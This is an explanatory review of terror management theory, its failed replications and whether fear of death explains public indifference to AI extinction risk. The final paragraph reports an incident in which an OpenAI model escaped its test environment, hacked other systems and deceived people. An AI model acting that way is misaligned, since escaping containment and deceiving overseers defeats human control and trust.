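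### What happens to the thought

Researchers include the distraction task because people seem to respond to thoughts of death in two stages. According to Wright's *Memento Mori* (2024), Greenberg and colleagues found in 1994 that death-related thoughts were hard to access immediately after a reminder of death but highly accessible later. In *A dual-process model of defense against conscious and unconscious death-related thoughts* (1999), the theory's founders settled on the explanation that people defend themselves differently depending on whether they are aware of the thought.

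Proximal defences are direct responses to conscious thoughts of death. People suppress the thought or argue it away. *Proximal and Distal Defense* describes how they distort their beliefs so that they seem to have many years left. A smoker, for example, might think of a grandfather who smoked until he was 95. This reasoning can make death seem far off, but not avoidable.

Distal defences begin when people have stopped thinking about death but the thought is still accessible outside awareness. People then defend their worldview, as when a judge sets a higher bond, or try to raise their self-esteem. Neither response has any logical connection with death. In the judges' experiment, a mood questionnaire came between the questions about death and the prostitution case. It was meant to measure mood, but it probably also distracted the judges from thoughts of death.

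Two other findings fit this account. Pyszczynski and colleagues report that when researchers flash reminders of death too briefly for people to notice, distal defences appear immediately. Wright describes a 1997 study in which people did a demanding mental task while being reminded of death. Death-related thoughts became more accessible and worldview defence increased, presumably because people had too little attention left to suppress the thoughts.

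Proximal defences include acting against a deadly threat, when people can, as well as denying it, because acting also helps them stop worrying about death. During the pandemic, some Americans compared COVID-19 to the flu or said that it killed only the old, but Pyszczynski and colleagues also cite surveys in which 92% followed the advice on avoiding infection to at least some extent. They count both responses as proximal defences. This makes the theory hard to refute with survey answers alone, since alarm and indifference can both count as signs of a fear of death.

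### Two predictions about extinction

Human extinction would include the death of the person thinking about it, so according to terror management theory the thought should work as a reminder of death. People can take precautions against a virus, but an individual can do very little to prevent extinction, which leaves few proximal defences other than suppressing the thought or denying the threat. The theory therefore predicts that people will avoid thinking about extinction, or say that it won't happen or won't happen for centuries. Once they are no longer thinking about it, they should put more effort into whatever gives them a sense of worth, such as their country, religion or career.

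The argument that people should find extinction alarming starts from symbolic immortality. When Daniel thinks about his own death, he can take comfort in expecting his daughter and his books to outlast him. If everyone died, his daughter would die too and nobody would be left to read his books, so he should find extinction more frightening than his own death. Someone who believed in heaven would lose less, because literal immortality doesn't depend on humanity surviving.

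Both predictions could be true of the same person. If extinction is the more frightening thought, Daniel has more reason to push it away, and he might truthfully tell a pollster that it doesn't worry him. The pollster would then learn little from his answer about how threatening he finds the idea. To separate the predictions, researchers have to change how much people rely on symbolic immortality, or how much they are thinking about death, and see how their answers change.

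### Future generations

If people cope with death through what outlives them, reminding them of death should make them care more about future generations. Wade-Benzoni (2006) predicted in *Legacies, Immortality, and the Future* that such reminders would make people more generous to future generations than to needy people alive today. That would reverse the usual pattern, in which people care less about benefits the further away those benefits are.

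The Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy* describes two experiments by Wade-Benzoni and colleagues that tested this. In one, people who might win $1,000 in a lottery could promise part of it to a charity. Those who had just read about an airline passenger's death in a freak accident promised more when the money would help the poor in the future than when it would help them now. In the other, people played an executive at an energy company that had discovered a cheap new source of energy. Reminders of death made them leave more of it to future users, and the more connected they felt to those users, the more they left. *It's Only a Matter of Time*, the paper on the experiments, describes this as a reversal of the usual preference for people in the present.

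In the lottery experiment, however, the comparison group read an emotionally neutral story, so any upsetting article might have had the same effect. Hu and colleagues included the dentist for this reason. They asked participants whose needs should have higher priority, the current generation's or future generations':

| Topic of the writing task | Put future generations first |
|---|---|
| Own death | 63% |
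| Visit to the dentist | 52% |
| Grocery shopping | 46% |

The difference between the death and shopping groups is statistically significant, but the difference between the death and dentist groups is not. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the true gap between death and the dentist could be as large as 25 points or slightly below zero. The result is in the direction the theory predicts, but it doesn't rule out a bad mood as the cause.

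Another result from the same experiment suggests that thinking about death doesn't make people more public-spirited in general. Hu and colleagues had people rate the importance of the United Nations' 17 goals for sustainable development from 1 to 5. People who had written about death gave the 12 mostly social goals an average rating of 3.73, compared with 3.99 for those who had written about the dentist and 4.00 for those who had written about shopping. Hu and colleagues suggest that Americans who were thinking about death defended their own culture against what they saw as a global agenda. This fits worldview defence, but it means that a reminder of death can make people care more about future generations and less about international efforts that might benefit those generations.

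Even firm evidence that people cope with death by thinking of future generations would support only one step in the argument that the prospect of extinction should alarm them. It would not show how people react when told there may be no future generations.

### Reactions to the end of humanity

*It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) tested that reaction in five studies. Participants read a scientific article predicting the end of humanity, and those who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted its conclusion less than those who didn't. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting* (Levesque, 2016) reports that both groups were about equally willing to accept an unrelated scientific article, so the believers were not simply more trusting.

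Lifshin and colleagues then had some of the believers think about symbolic immortality before reading the article. These believers agreed with it less than those who had thought about their own death or about dental pain. The pattern remained in the last study, where the article put the end 50 to 200 years away, late enough that participants could expect even their grandchildren to escape it. People therefore seem to mind the loss of a human future for its own sake, not only because they fear for their families.

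So the threat to symbolic immortality does appear to matter, but the people it affected most responded by disbelieving the article. People who think humanity won't end have no reason to be alarmed about it. The threat may therefore lead people to think extinction is unlikely, just as avoidance does, rather than alarm them as seemed likely.

Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2025), in *Apocalypse Now*, combined the two kinds of threat by showing people an apocalyptic, destructive or neutral video, with or without a reminder of their own death. Death-related thoughts were most accessible among people who had both the apocalyptic video and the reminder, yet these people defended their worldview less. An earlier poster on the experiment, *Thoughts of Human Extinction under Mortality Salience Reduce Worldview Defense* (Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast, 2024), reports that the destructive video did not have this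 effect. Plausibly, people see less point in defending a culture that might soon die out.

Rihs and colleagues interpret the greater accessibility of death-related thoughts as a sign of stronger proximal defences. That is debatable, because successful suppression should make these thoughts less accessible, at least at first. The result could equally mean that people tried to suppress thoughts of extinction and failed, or that they didn't try.

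There is also weak evidence that the thought of extinction affects people less than the thought of their own death. *To Fight Calamity or Forfeit Humanity* (Donnelly, 2010), an undergraduate thesis, found that a reminder of personal death increased people's preference for environmentally friendly products more than a prompt about extinction through global warming did. The extinction prompt should have had the larger effect, since it was directly about the environment. Perhaps the participants didn't believe that global warming would kill everyone, or perhaps "humanity" didn't make them think of themselves.

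## Have the experiments on reminders of death been replicated?

Researchers have replicated one part of terror management theory, but not the part that links thoughts of death to people's attitudes. In a large international experiment, students who wrote about their own death came up with slightly more death-related words afterwards. Another large experiment found no sign that such reminders make people defend their worldview, and several smaller experiments also failed to find this effect. The international experiment also casts doubt on the idea that people first suppress thoughts of death, which then return later.

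### The published experiments

Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher made the best-known case for the effect in 2010, with a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of 277 experiments on mortality salience. The average correlation between writing about death and responding as the theory predicts was 0.35. That is equivalent to a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.75, where $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. With an effect that large, the average person who had written about death would score higher than about 77% of the people who hadn't.

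The average effect in published experiments can be far too high if the failures stay unpublished. Journals prefer positive results, and researchers often don't write up experiments that found no effect. This publication bias inflates the average most when experiments are small, because a small experiment can reach statistical significance only by overestimating a modest effect. Experiments on mortality salience have typically had around 28 people in each group. With groups that small, the observed $d$ has to be at least 0.54 to be significant. The table shows roughly what would happen if journals published only significant results in the predicted direction.

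| True effect ($d$) | Share of experiments that succeed | Average effect in published experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 40 | 0.65 |
| 0.37 | 1 in 4 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 4 in 5 | 0.85 |

So an average of 0.75 is about what a real effect half that size would produce, and not far above what no effect would produce. Unpublished failures alone probably can't explain the whole literature, since getting 277 successes at a rate of 1 in 40 would take about 11,000 experiments. But researchers can make a success much more likely by measuring several outcomes and reporting the one that worked.

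Many failed experiments seem to be missing from this literature. Replication Index, a blog that examines the credibility of psychological research, plotted the reported effects and found hardly any below zero. Even if the true effect were 0.37, about one in twelve experiments with 28 people per group should come out below zero by chance.

Chen, Heine and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias*, tried to correct for the missing results, using between 643 and 825 studies depending on the analysis. Selection models, which estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, still showed an overall effect, but a method that extrapolates from small studies to an infinitely large one put the effect slightly below zero. Two other methods estimated that an exact repeat of a typical successful experiment, with the same number of new participants, would succeed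 only 19% to 25% of the time.

Chen and colleagues concluded that some of the effects are real, but that many individual findings may be spurious. They advised anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18 ($d$ of about 0.37) and to put 200 people in each group.

Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) argues from the same data that even this is too generous. With unpublished failures included, the share of all experiments that would succeed could be as low as 5%, the rate expected from chance alone. The blog's best estimate is that up to 43% of the significant results are false positives, with a margin of error from 20% to 100%. Only 15 results are too strong for chance or selective reporting to explain, and according to the blog, fraud or calculation errors could have produced those.

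If the true effect is 0.37, an experiment with 200 people per group should detect it about 95% of the time. Replication Index puts the chance below 50% because it estimates a smaller true effect. Chen and colleagues and their critic agree that nobody can tell from the published results which experiments are sound, and this matters more for judging any one experiment. Identifying the sound ones takes large experiments that are published whatever their results.

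### Many Labs 4

The largest such test of worldview defence was designed to find out whether replications fail because the people who run them lack the necessary expertise, as some psychologists argue. In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories repeated the same experiment with and without expert advice. The researchers chose mortality salience because the effect had strong support but might depend on specialist know-how.

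The replication team chose the first study in the 1994 paper by Greenberg and colleagues, which also reported that death-related thoughts return after a delay. In the study, Americans read one essay in favour of the United States and one against it. Those who had thought about their own death preferred the pro-American writer by a wider margin than those who had thought about watching television.

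Half of the laboratories, chosen at random, had to design their own replication of the study without asking any experts. The other half followed a set procedure that included changes and informal tips from several of the original authors. Together, the laboratories tested more than 2,200 people.

Neither group of laboratories found the effect, so the project couldn't show whether expert advice helps. In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues put the final report's overall estimate at 0.07, on a scale almost identical to $d$, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Even the top of that range is less than half of the 0.37 that Chen and colleagues recommend assuming. Their corrected figure may be right for the literature as a whole, but it looks too high for this classic experiment.

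The timing may have affected the results. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, before and after Donald Trump's first election as president, and at least one of the original authors said they would not have run the study then. Perhaps Americans disagreed too much then about what a defence of their country should sound like. Klein and colleagues accept that the effect might appear only in certain political climates. They also say the field needs a convincing demonstration of the basic effect, with the predictions and analyses fixed in advance.

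### The dispute over who should count

In 2020 Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, a founder of the theory, objected that Klein and colleagues had departed from their own preregistered plan. They read the plan as requiring at least 40 people in each of the two groups at every laboratory. When they left out the laboratories that fell short, they found a significant effect in line with the original.

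The dispute also covered which participants to include in the analysis. The original researchers had advised that the effect might appear only among white participants born in the United States, or only among those who also identified strongly with American culture. A person who doesn't see America as part of their worldview has no reason to defend it when they think about death. This is a sensible reading of the theory, but each restriction leaves fewer people to analyse.

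Hoogeveen and colleagues reanalysed the data using both sides' rules and rules of their own. They calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. In the table, a figure above 1 supports no effect, and one below 1 supports an effect of the same size in every laboratory.

| Rules | Participants included | Number | Estimated effect ($d$), with 95% interval | Bayes factor for no effect |
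|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | All | 1,544 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) | 5.4 |
| Chatard and colleagues | All | 699 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) | 2.2 |
| Chatard and colleagues | White and US-born | 378 | 0.14 (−0.11 to 0.39) | 0.95 |
| Chatard and colleagues | Also strongly American in identity | 225 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49) | 0.79 |
| Hoogeveen and colleagues | All | 2,211 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 10.3 |
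| Hoogeveen and colleagues | White and US-born | 983 | −0.04 (−0.20 to 0.12) | 14.0 |
| Hoogeveen and colleagues | Also strongly American in identity | 272 | 0.05 (−0.22 to 0.32) | 2.8 |

Under Chatard and colleagues' rules, the estimate rises as the sample is narrowed to the people the theory is about, as it would if the effect were real. But the intervals also widen until they rule out very little, and the last analysis uses only about a tenth of the people tested. When Hoogeveen and colleagues applied the same restrictions to participants from all the laboratories, the estimate didn't rise in the same way. The 983 white, American-born participants showed, if anything, a tiny effect in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

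Hoogeveen and colleagues then ran every distinct combination of the proposed rules, 45 in all. Two of these analyses favoured an effect, but only by 1.5 to 1 and 1.7 to 1, and both used less than half of the data. This largely answers the objection. Chatard and colleagues may be right about what the plan required, but following it leaves too few people to establish an effect, and the analyses with the most people count against one.

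In *Preprint*, a summary of an earlier version of the reanalysis, Haaf reports estimates between 0.03 and 0.18 and says that effects this small make the whole field uninformative. That conclusion is too broad to draw from a reanalysis of one experiment. But even if the true effect were 0.18, researchers would need nearly 500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and hardly any of the classic experiments had close to that many.

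### Other failed replications

Many Labs 4 repeated only one experiment, in one country, so it matters whether other attempts did better. Sætrevik and Sjåstad, in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, ran one experiment with 101 people in a Norwegian laboratory and another with 784 Americans online. Both experiments tested whether reminders of death increase patriotism and also measured people's willingness to help others. Pedersen (2019), in *Failed pre-registered replication of mortality salience effects in traditional and novel measures*, notes that the Norwegian experiment used the traditional essay task.

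Neither experiment reproduced the effect. An experiment with 784 people in two equal groups should detect an effect of 0.37 more than 99% of the time, so the American experiment is unlikely to have missed an effect that large by chance.

*Not so terrifying after all* reports failures that Stanislav Treger, Erik Benau and Alix Timko did not expect. They used standard procedures, but when they pooled their results, the effect did not differ significantly from zero. They wondered whether people recruited online might respond less than students in a laboratory. That could explain Sætrevik and Sjåstad's American result too, but not their Norwegian one.

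*Are we truly special and unique?* (Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues, 2019) reports another failed replication. In the original 2001 experiment, people who had thought about death preferred an essay that set humans apart from animals. That essay wasn't about patriotism, so the failures aren't limited to experiments that used essays about America.

Some of the theory's sympathisers have come to similar conclusions about what the field needs. Burke, who led the 2010 meta-analysis, also co-wrote *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of whether reminders of death make people follow social norms more closely. It calls for large preregistered experiments and more specific theorising about when the effect should appear. Unless researchers predict this in advance, they can always explain a failure afterwards.

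### Does writing about death bring it to mind?

All of these experiments tested the end of the process, where people change their attitudes. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested the beginning by repeating the third study in a 2012 paper by Trafimow and Hughes, which had measured death-thought accessibility (how easily thoughts of death come to mind). The replication involved 3,447 students in 22 laboratories across 11 countries. Trafimow and Hughes reviewed the plan before data collection began, and Rife and colleagues made all the changes they asked for.

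The students answered the two standard questions about either their own death or dental pain. Half then went straight to a word task, while the others first read a short article about a renovated hotel and answered four questions about it. For the word task, some students had to make five words from a set of letters, as in the 2012 study. The rest completed 25 word fragments, six of which could become death-related words. Rife and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the students, including any who had heard of terror management theory.

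| Comparison | Making words from letters | Completing fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Death compared with dental pain | 0.06 more death words | 0.17 more death words |
| Death with no delay compared with death after a delay | 0.11 more death words | 0.20 more death words |

All four differences are statistically significant, so the standard task does bring death to mind, but only slightly. On average, every six students who wrote about death before completing the fragments produced about one extra death-related word between them. The 2012 study compared students who wrote about death and had no delay with everyone else, and found a difference of 0.36 words. The direct repeat of that comparison found a difference of 0.08.

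The students took part during the COVID-19 pandemic, in the year from spring 2020. Rife and colleagues think the pandemic may have made the effect larger than usual. But if students in both groups already had death on their minds, the pandemic could just as well have made the effect smaller. Sonmez (2024) suggests this may be one reason why reminders of death had no effect on shoppers' preferences in two experiments from the same period.

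The result also doesn't show that death is special. People who have just spent several minutes writing about dying should find it easier to think of "coffin", just as people who have written about the sea should find it easier to think of "boat", an effect psychologists call priming. Terror management theory makes a much stronger claim, that thoughts of death set off defences that other unpleasant thoughts don't. Rife and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing the effect of thinking about death with the effects of thinking about other topics.

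### The wrong pattern over time

The results on delay are a bigger problem for the theory than the small effect size. If the dual-process account is right, students who went straight to the word task should still have been suppressing thoughts of death, and so produced fewer death-related words than those who read about the hotel first. Instead, they produced more on both tasks, as Trafimow and Hughes had found in 2012.

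If the two groups who wrote about death were about equal in size, the averages suggest that students with no delay completed roughly 0.27 more fragments as death-related words than the dental pain group, and those with a delay completed roughly 0.07 more. On the letter task, almost none of the effect remained after the delay. Most experiments on worldview defence measure attitudes after a similar distraction. These figures suggest that death is by then hardly more on people's minds than it would be after writing about dental pain.

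This result conflicts with a 2015 meta-analysis by Steinman and Updegraff, which found greater death-thought accessibility in studies with longer delays. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2010 meta-analysis, which found larger effects on attitudes after longer delays. If both that finding and Rife and colleagues' are right, attitudes change most when thoughts of death have faded, so those thoughts are unlikely to be the cause. It is more likely that publication bias distorted the earlier averages, since researchers who expected a delay to matter had good reason to publish experiments in which it did.

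*Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a comment on the replication, argues that researchers added the idea of suppression after the fact to explain why attitudes often changed only after a delay. It warns that ignoring the contradiction "trends toward degenerative science", in which researchers protect a theory by adding assumptions instead of testing new predictions. The criticism of the standard account seems fair, but the only distraction in the experiment was a short article about a hotel, and a longer or more demanding one might produce a different pattern. The experiment also made people write about death, so it can't show what they do when they are free to change the subject.

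### From death thoughts to attitudes

The findings of Rife and colleagues and of Many Labs 4 can both be right, because Rife and colleagues measured only the words that came to mind, while the laboratories in Many Labs 4 tested attitudes. Rife and colleagues suggest that reminders may bring death to mind without making people defend their culture. Alternatively, they suggest, thoughts of death may make people defend their culture, but a writing task is too weak to trigger this.

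*Multilab Replications Provide Theoretical and Methodological Insight*, a second comment on the replication, develops the latter argument. Of the students who wrote about death and went straight to the letter task, fewer than a quarter produced any death-related words. If people defend their worldview only when death is much more on their minds than it was for these students, failing to find that defence after such a weak reminder is little evidence against the theory.

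This would save the theory but not the experiments that made it well known, since most of them used the same two questions. It would also limit what the theory could explain outside the laboratory. If describing one's own death in detail is too weak a reminder to change attitudes, a passing mention of death in a news story or a survey question is unlikely to change them.

Given these replications, the older attitude experiments provide little evidence on their own. Rosenblatt and colleagues had 22 judges, so the effect had to be at least 0.89 to reach significance, more than twice the size Chen and colleagues now recommend assuming. The same doubt applies to Rihs and colleagues' finding that an apocalyptic video reduced worldview defence, because they explained it as an exception to an effect that may not exist. The replications cast less doubt on the work of Lifshin and colleagues, who measured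 whether people accepted an article predicting the end of humanity. That measure doesn't depend on a reminder of personal death changing people's view of their country. However, none of these replications repeated Lifshin and colleagues' studies.

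## Does avoidance of death thoughts explain the low ranking of AI extinction?

Avoidance of death thoughts may contribute to the low ranking of AI extinction, but it is probably not the main reason. No published experiment seems to have tested the idea with AI, and most of the indirect evidence suggests that people disregard extinction because they find it hard to believe. They respond strongly to some other AI harms that involve death, and more people worry about nuclear weapons ending humanity than about AI ending it.

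### The argument for avoidance

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the fullest case that the public avoids thinking about AI extinction because it reminds them of death. They take the danger seriously and want to know why other people have not responded to the warnings as they did. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries about AI in June 2025.

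Trippenbach and colleagues start from terror management theory, which they take to mean that people minimise, avoid or reject whatever reminds them of dying. A warning that AI will kill everyone, such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", is an unusually blunt reminder. They argue that people may notice the warning because it is so bold, but that most will then dismiss it. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with it, in which case spreading it more widely would not help.

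Avoiding thoughts of death could explain why some voters in *The Argument*'s poll thought AI likely to drive humanity extinct but didn't name it as a top issue. Low perceived likelihood can't explain this, since these voters considered extinction likely. They might answer honestly when a pollster raises the subject, then put it out of their minds.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer two explanations in addition to avoidance. They argue that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes forecasts of very fast AI progress feel unrealistic, and that extinction has no connection with anyone's personal experience.

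PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, gives a looser version of the argument on its web page *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. It lists denial of death among more than a dozen obstacles, along with the fear of ridicule and the fact that every past prediction of the end of the world was wrong. PauseAI thinks that many people laugh at the risk, or call it a conspiracy, because taking it seriously would be frightening. *The influence of mortality reminders*, a study of food safety perceptions during the pandemic, includes trivialising a danger among the ways people get rid of conscious thoughts of death. PauseAI's explanation therefore fits the theory, although people also laugh at claims they just find absurd.

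People can avoid the subject of AI risk for reasons that have little to do with death, as in PauseAI's best example of avoidance. Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on modern AI, explained why he had taken so long to worry about it by saying, "I didn't want to think too much about it". He said this was because it is hard to accept that one's life's work might be dangerous.

The research that Trippenbach and colleagues cite for avoidance is mostly about distal (indirect) defences. It includes Rosenblatt and colleagues' experiment with judges and a 2024 study of how reminders of death affect people's attitudes to brands. Neither study shows people turning away from information about a deadly risk, and large replications have failed to find the best-known distal defence.

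*Coping with mortality salience* describes a more relevant finding. Cues of a terrorist attack made people more anxious about death, and this led them to avoid information. For the argument to hold, people would have to do the same with a danger they have never experienced and may not believe in. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that their application of the theory to AI is "inferential" and say they have no direct experimental evidence for it.

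### The message test

There is evidence that extinction is a weak campaign theme. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans recruited online, and weighted the sample to match the population. They tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In this method, called maximum difference scaling, a message that people pick equally often as most and least compelling scores about zero, and one that they mostly pick as least compelling scores below zero. Each message appeared about 3,500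 times, so chance is unlikely to explain large differences in score.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children also did very well and had the most consistent results. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success. People were more likely to pick the messages about inequality and mental health as the worst.

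Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". But in their detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method has the advantage of forcing people to choose, which most polls on AI worries don't do. But it measures only how the 18 messages compare with one another, so a theme could rank first without moving anyone, and a message could score below zero even if it made people eager to sign a petition.

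Three messages are also a very small sample of a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that the theme's average rose to about zero when Trippenbach and colleagues left it out. Poor wording could also have lowered the score for existential risk, but it is less likely to explain the whole result because that theme scored low across most groups.

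More importantly, every explanation predicts the same result. Someone might pick the extinction message as the least compelling because extinction frightens them, because they think it far-fetched, or because they can't see what a petition would do about it. Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure death-thought accessibility, and respondents could not avoid the subject because they had to read the messages to choose between them.

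It is also unclear how well the choices predict action. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. People may therefore care most about the theme that won the test but be more likely to contact a politician about another.

### Deadly harms that people don't avoid

If people avoided the subject of AI extinction because it involves death, other subjects involving death should have ranked low too. But weapons of mass destruction ranked above inequality, which does not involve death. Participants in focus groups on the risks to children also repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers who died by suicide after long involvement with AI chatbots.

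Trippenbach and colleagues' data on Google searches show the same interest in these deaths. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in October 2024 and August 2025, when the news reported each teenager's death, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout. The Center for AI Safety's statement produced a peak in May 2023, but the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, that November had little effect. People were willing to look up a death connected with AI when the person who died was identified.

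A supporter of the avoidance explanation could reply that another person's suicide doesn't threaten the reader's own life. A parent who reads about Adam Raine fears for a child and can act, for example by checking the child's phone. Extinction would kill the parent too, and the parent has no obvious way to guard against it. The distinction is reasonable, but it means people are avoiding helplessness or a threat to themselves, not death in general.

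Nuclear war threatens everyone and leaves individuals as helpless as an AI catastrophe would. Yet in YouGov's April 2023 poll, concern about nuclear weapons ending humanity was 20 points higher than concern about AI doing so. Both questions described the same outcome, so a general tendency to avoid thinking about extinction should have lowered both figures, and something else must explain the difference.

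Trippenbach and colleagues discuss nuclear war because *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, changed public attitudes. They attribute this to people's familiarity with images of Hiroshima and to many viewers having lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. They may well be right, but in that case familiarity determines whether people engage with the end of the world, and the fear of death, which was surely as strong in 1983 as it is now, does not stop them.

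The best defence of the avoidance explanation is that people can deny a danger only if it is open to doubt. On this view, everyone would like to dismiss the dangers of both nuclear weapons and AI, but nobody can pretend that nuclear weapons don't exist, whereas it is easy to think of AI extinction as science fiction. Lifshin and colleagues' finding about believers in an immortal soul gives this some support, because what people stood to lose seemed to affect whether they accepted that humanity would end.

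Some people who avoid thinking about extinction might tell a pollster that they aren't sure how concerned they are. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 18% gave that answer. Even if all of them were secretly worried, concern about extinction would rise only from 45% to 63%, still 13 points below concern about jobs. For avoidance to explain the whole gap, many of the people who said they were not concerned would also have to be worried, perhaps without realizing it.

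Trippenbach and colleagues also report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, while 57% in their own five-country survey were concerned about its effect on jobs. Losing control of AI need not kill anyone, so this doesn't rule out that people avoid thinking about extinction. But it does show that people can worry about a large and unfamiliar AI risk about as much as they worry about work.

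### The nearest experiments

Researchers have studied death thoughts in connection with several other large threats, and pandemics are the closest comparison with detailed results. Leung, Chew and Caltabiano (2024), in *Do Pandemics Trigger Death Thoughts?*, had participants read about a new flu virus and write about catching it. In the severe version, the virus was highly contagious and killed 1% of those infected. In the mild version, it killed 0.02%. Other participants wrote about their own death or about dental pain. Half of the participants then completed word fragments right away, and the other half first rated their emotions and did a task about a short story.

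| Topic of the writing task | Average death-related words, no delay | Average death-related words, after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Own death | 2.27 | 1.96 |
| Severe flu | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| Mild flu | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Dental pain | 1.75 | 2.04 |

The threat of a deadly virus had no visible effect on how many death-related words people produced, and none of the differences between topics or between delays was statistically significant. But with 203 people in eight groups, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, like the one Rife and colleagues later found with thousands of students. Leung and colleagues also had to leave out 246 people, many of whom had copied their answers from the internet or typed single words.

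Their second study, with 163 people, used measures that they expected to be more sensitive. In one, participants pressed a key as soon as they recognised a real word on the screen. People with death on their minds should recognise words such as "skull" faster. These are the average times in thousandths of a second:

| Type of word | Own death | Severe flu | Dental pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-related | 522 | 496 | 546 |
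| Threatening, but not about death | 546 | 524 | 570 |
| Positive | 515 | 493 | 542 |

People who had written about the flu recognised death-related words about 50 milliseconds faster than people who had written about dental pain, a statistically significant difference. But they were also 48 milliseconds faster on words such as "kindness". The flu group probably just had faster people in it, or writing about the flu made them more alert. A questionnaire on death anxiety and a test of whether death-related words drew people's attention showed no effect.

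Two 2017 experiments on Ebola, cited by Leung and colleagues, had more success. People who wrote about catching the disease came up with more death-related words than a control group. Ebola kills a large share of the people who catch it, whereas some participants in the flu study wrote that precautions would protect them, so they weren't worried. A threat may therefore bring death to mind only if it seems both deadly and hard to escape. AI extinction would meet both conditions, but only for people who believe the threat is real.

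The experiments on robots measured a different kind of threat. In *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort*, Dolan (2026) reports three experiments by Feng Yu and colleagues in China. In the first, with 270 people, those who read that robots might replace human workers felt less in control of their lives than those who read that robots were a fad. The less control people felt, the more they preferred a society with clear ranks. The second experiment, with 400 people, found no such effect among participants who had first written about a time when they were in control. In the third, with 458 people, videos of capable robots increased the preference for hierarchy only among people who had read that society was disorderly and unprepared.

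A wish for clear ranks looks a lot like worldview defence, since both give people a sense of order when they feel threatened. Yu and colleagues could explain this wish by a loss of control, without referring to death. So if people cling to their culture after reading about AI extinction, researchers will not know whether fear of death was the cause unless they also measure death thoughts.

Research on climate change has the opposite limitation. Shriver, in *Scared Into Consuming*, expected a frightening climate video to increase anxiety about death, but wanted to know whether it made people more materialistic, not whether they avoided the subject. The experiment by Rihs and colleagues comes closest to the evidence needed, because it suggests that an apocalyptic video can increase thoughts of death, at least in people already thinking about death. But the participants had no choice about watching,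 so the result can't show whether they would have avoided the video.

More evidence may come from ORI's *The End of the World*, an American research project that began in May 2025. It describes the scientific literature on public views of human extinction as "scanty". It plans national surveys and experiments that measure, among other things, whether people intend to look for more information, which is a much better measure of avoidance than a question about worry.

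### What happens when the threat becomes more believable?

If people ignore AI extinction because they think it's far-fetched, good evidence of the risk should make them more concerned. But if they ignore it because it frightens them, such evidence should frighten them more and give them more reason to avoid thinking about it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard University in March 2026. The event included a talk, a conversation and a question session about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is the phrase that Trippenbach and colleagues expected most people to dismiss. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or a severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who had known little about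 the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them.

According to terror management theory, people deny a deadly threat most strongly while they are consciously thinking about it. These people had just spent an entire event thinking about one, so their denial should have been at its strongest. However, anyone who couldn't bear the subject would have stayed at home, and 93% of the audience already thought that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The result shows that some people don't react with denial, but not how common they are.

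Focus groups that the research company Engagious held in July and August 2026 are closer to a test of the general public. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how liberal and conservative Americans reacted as they listened to messages about AI. The first round's message cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as evidence that catastrophe was possible. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, and participants saw catastrophe as conjecture.

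Engagious then rewrote the message around a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The incident became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them, and Engagious reports that the new message had a "sizable persuasive effect".

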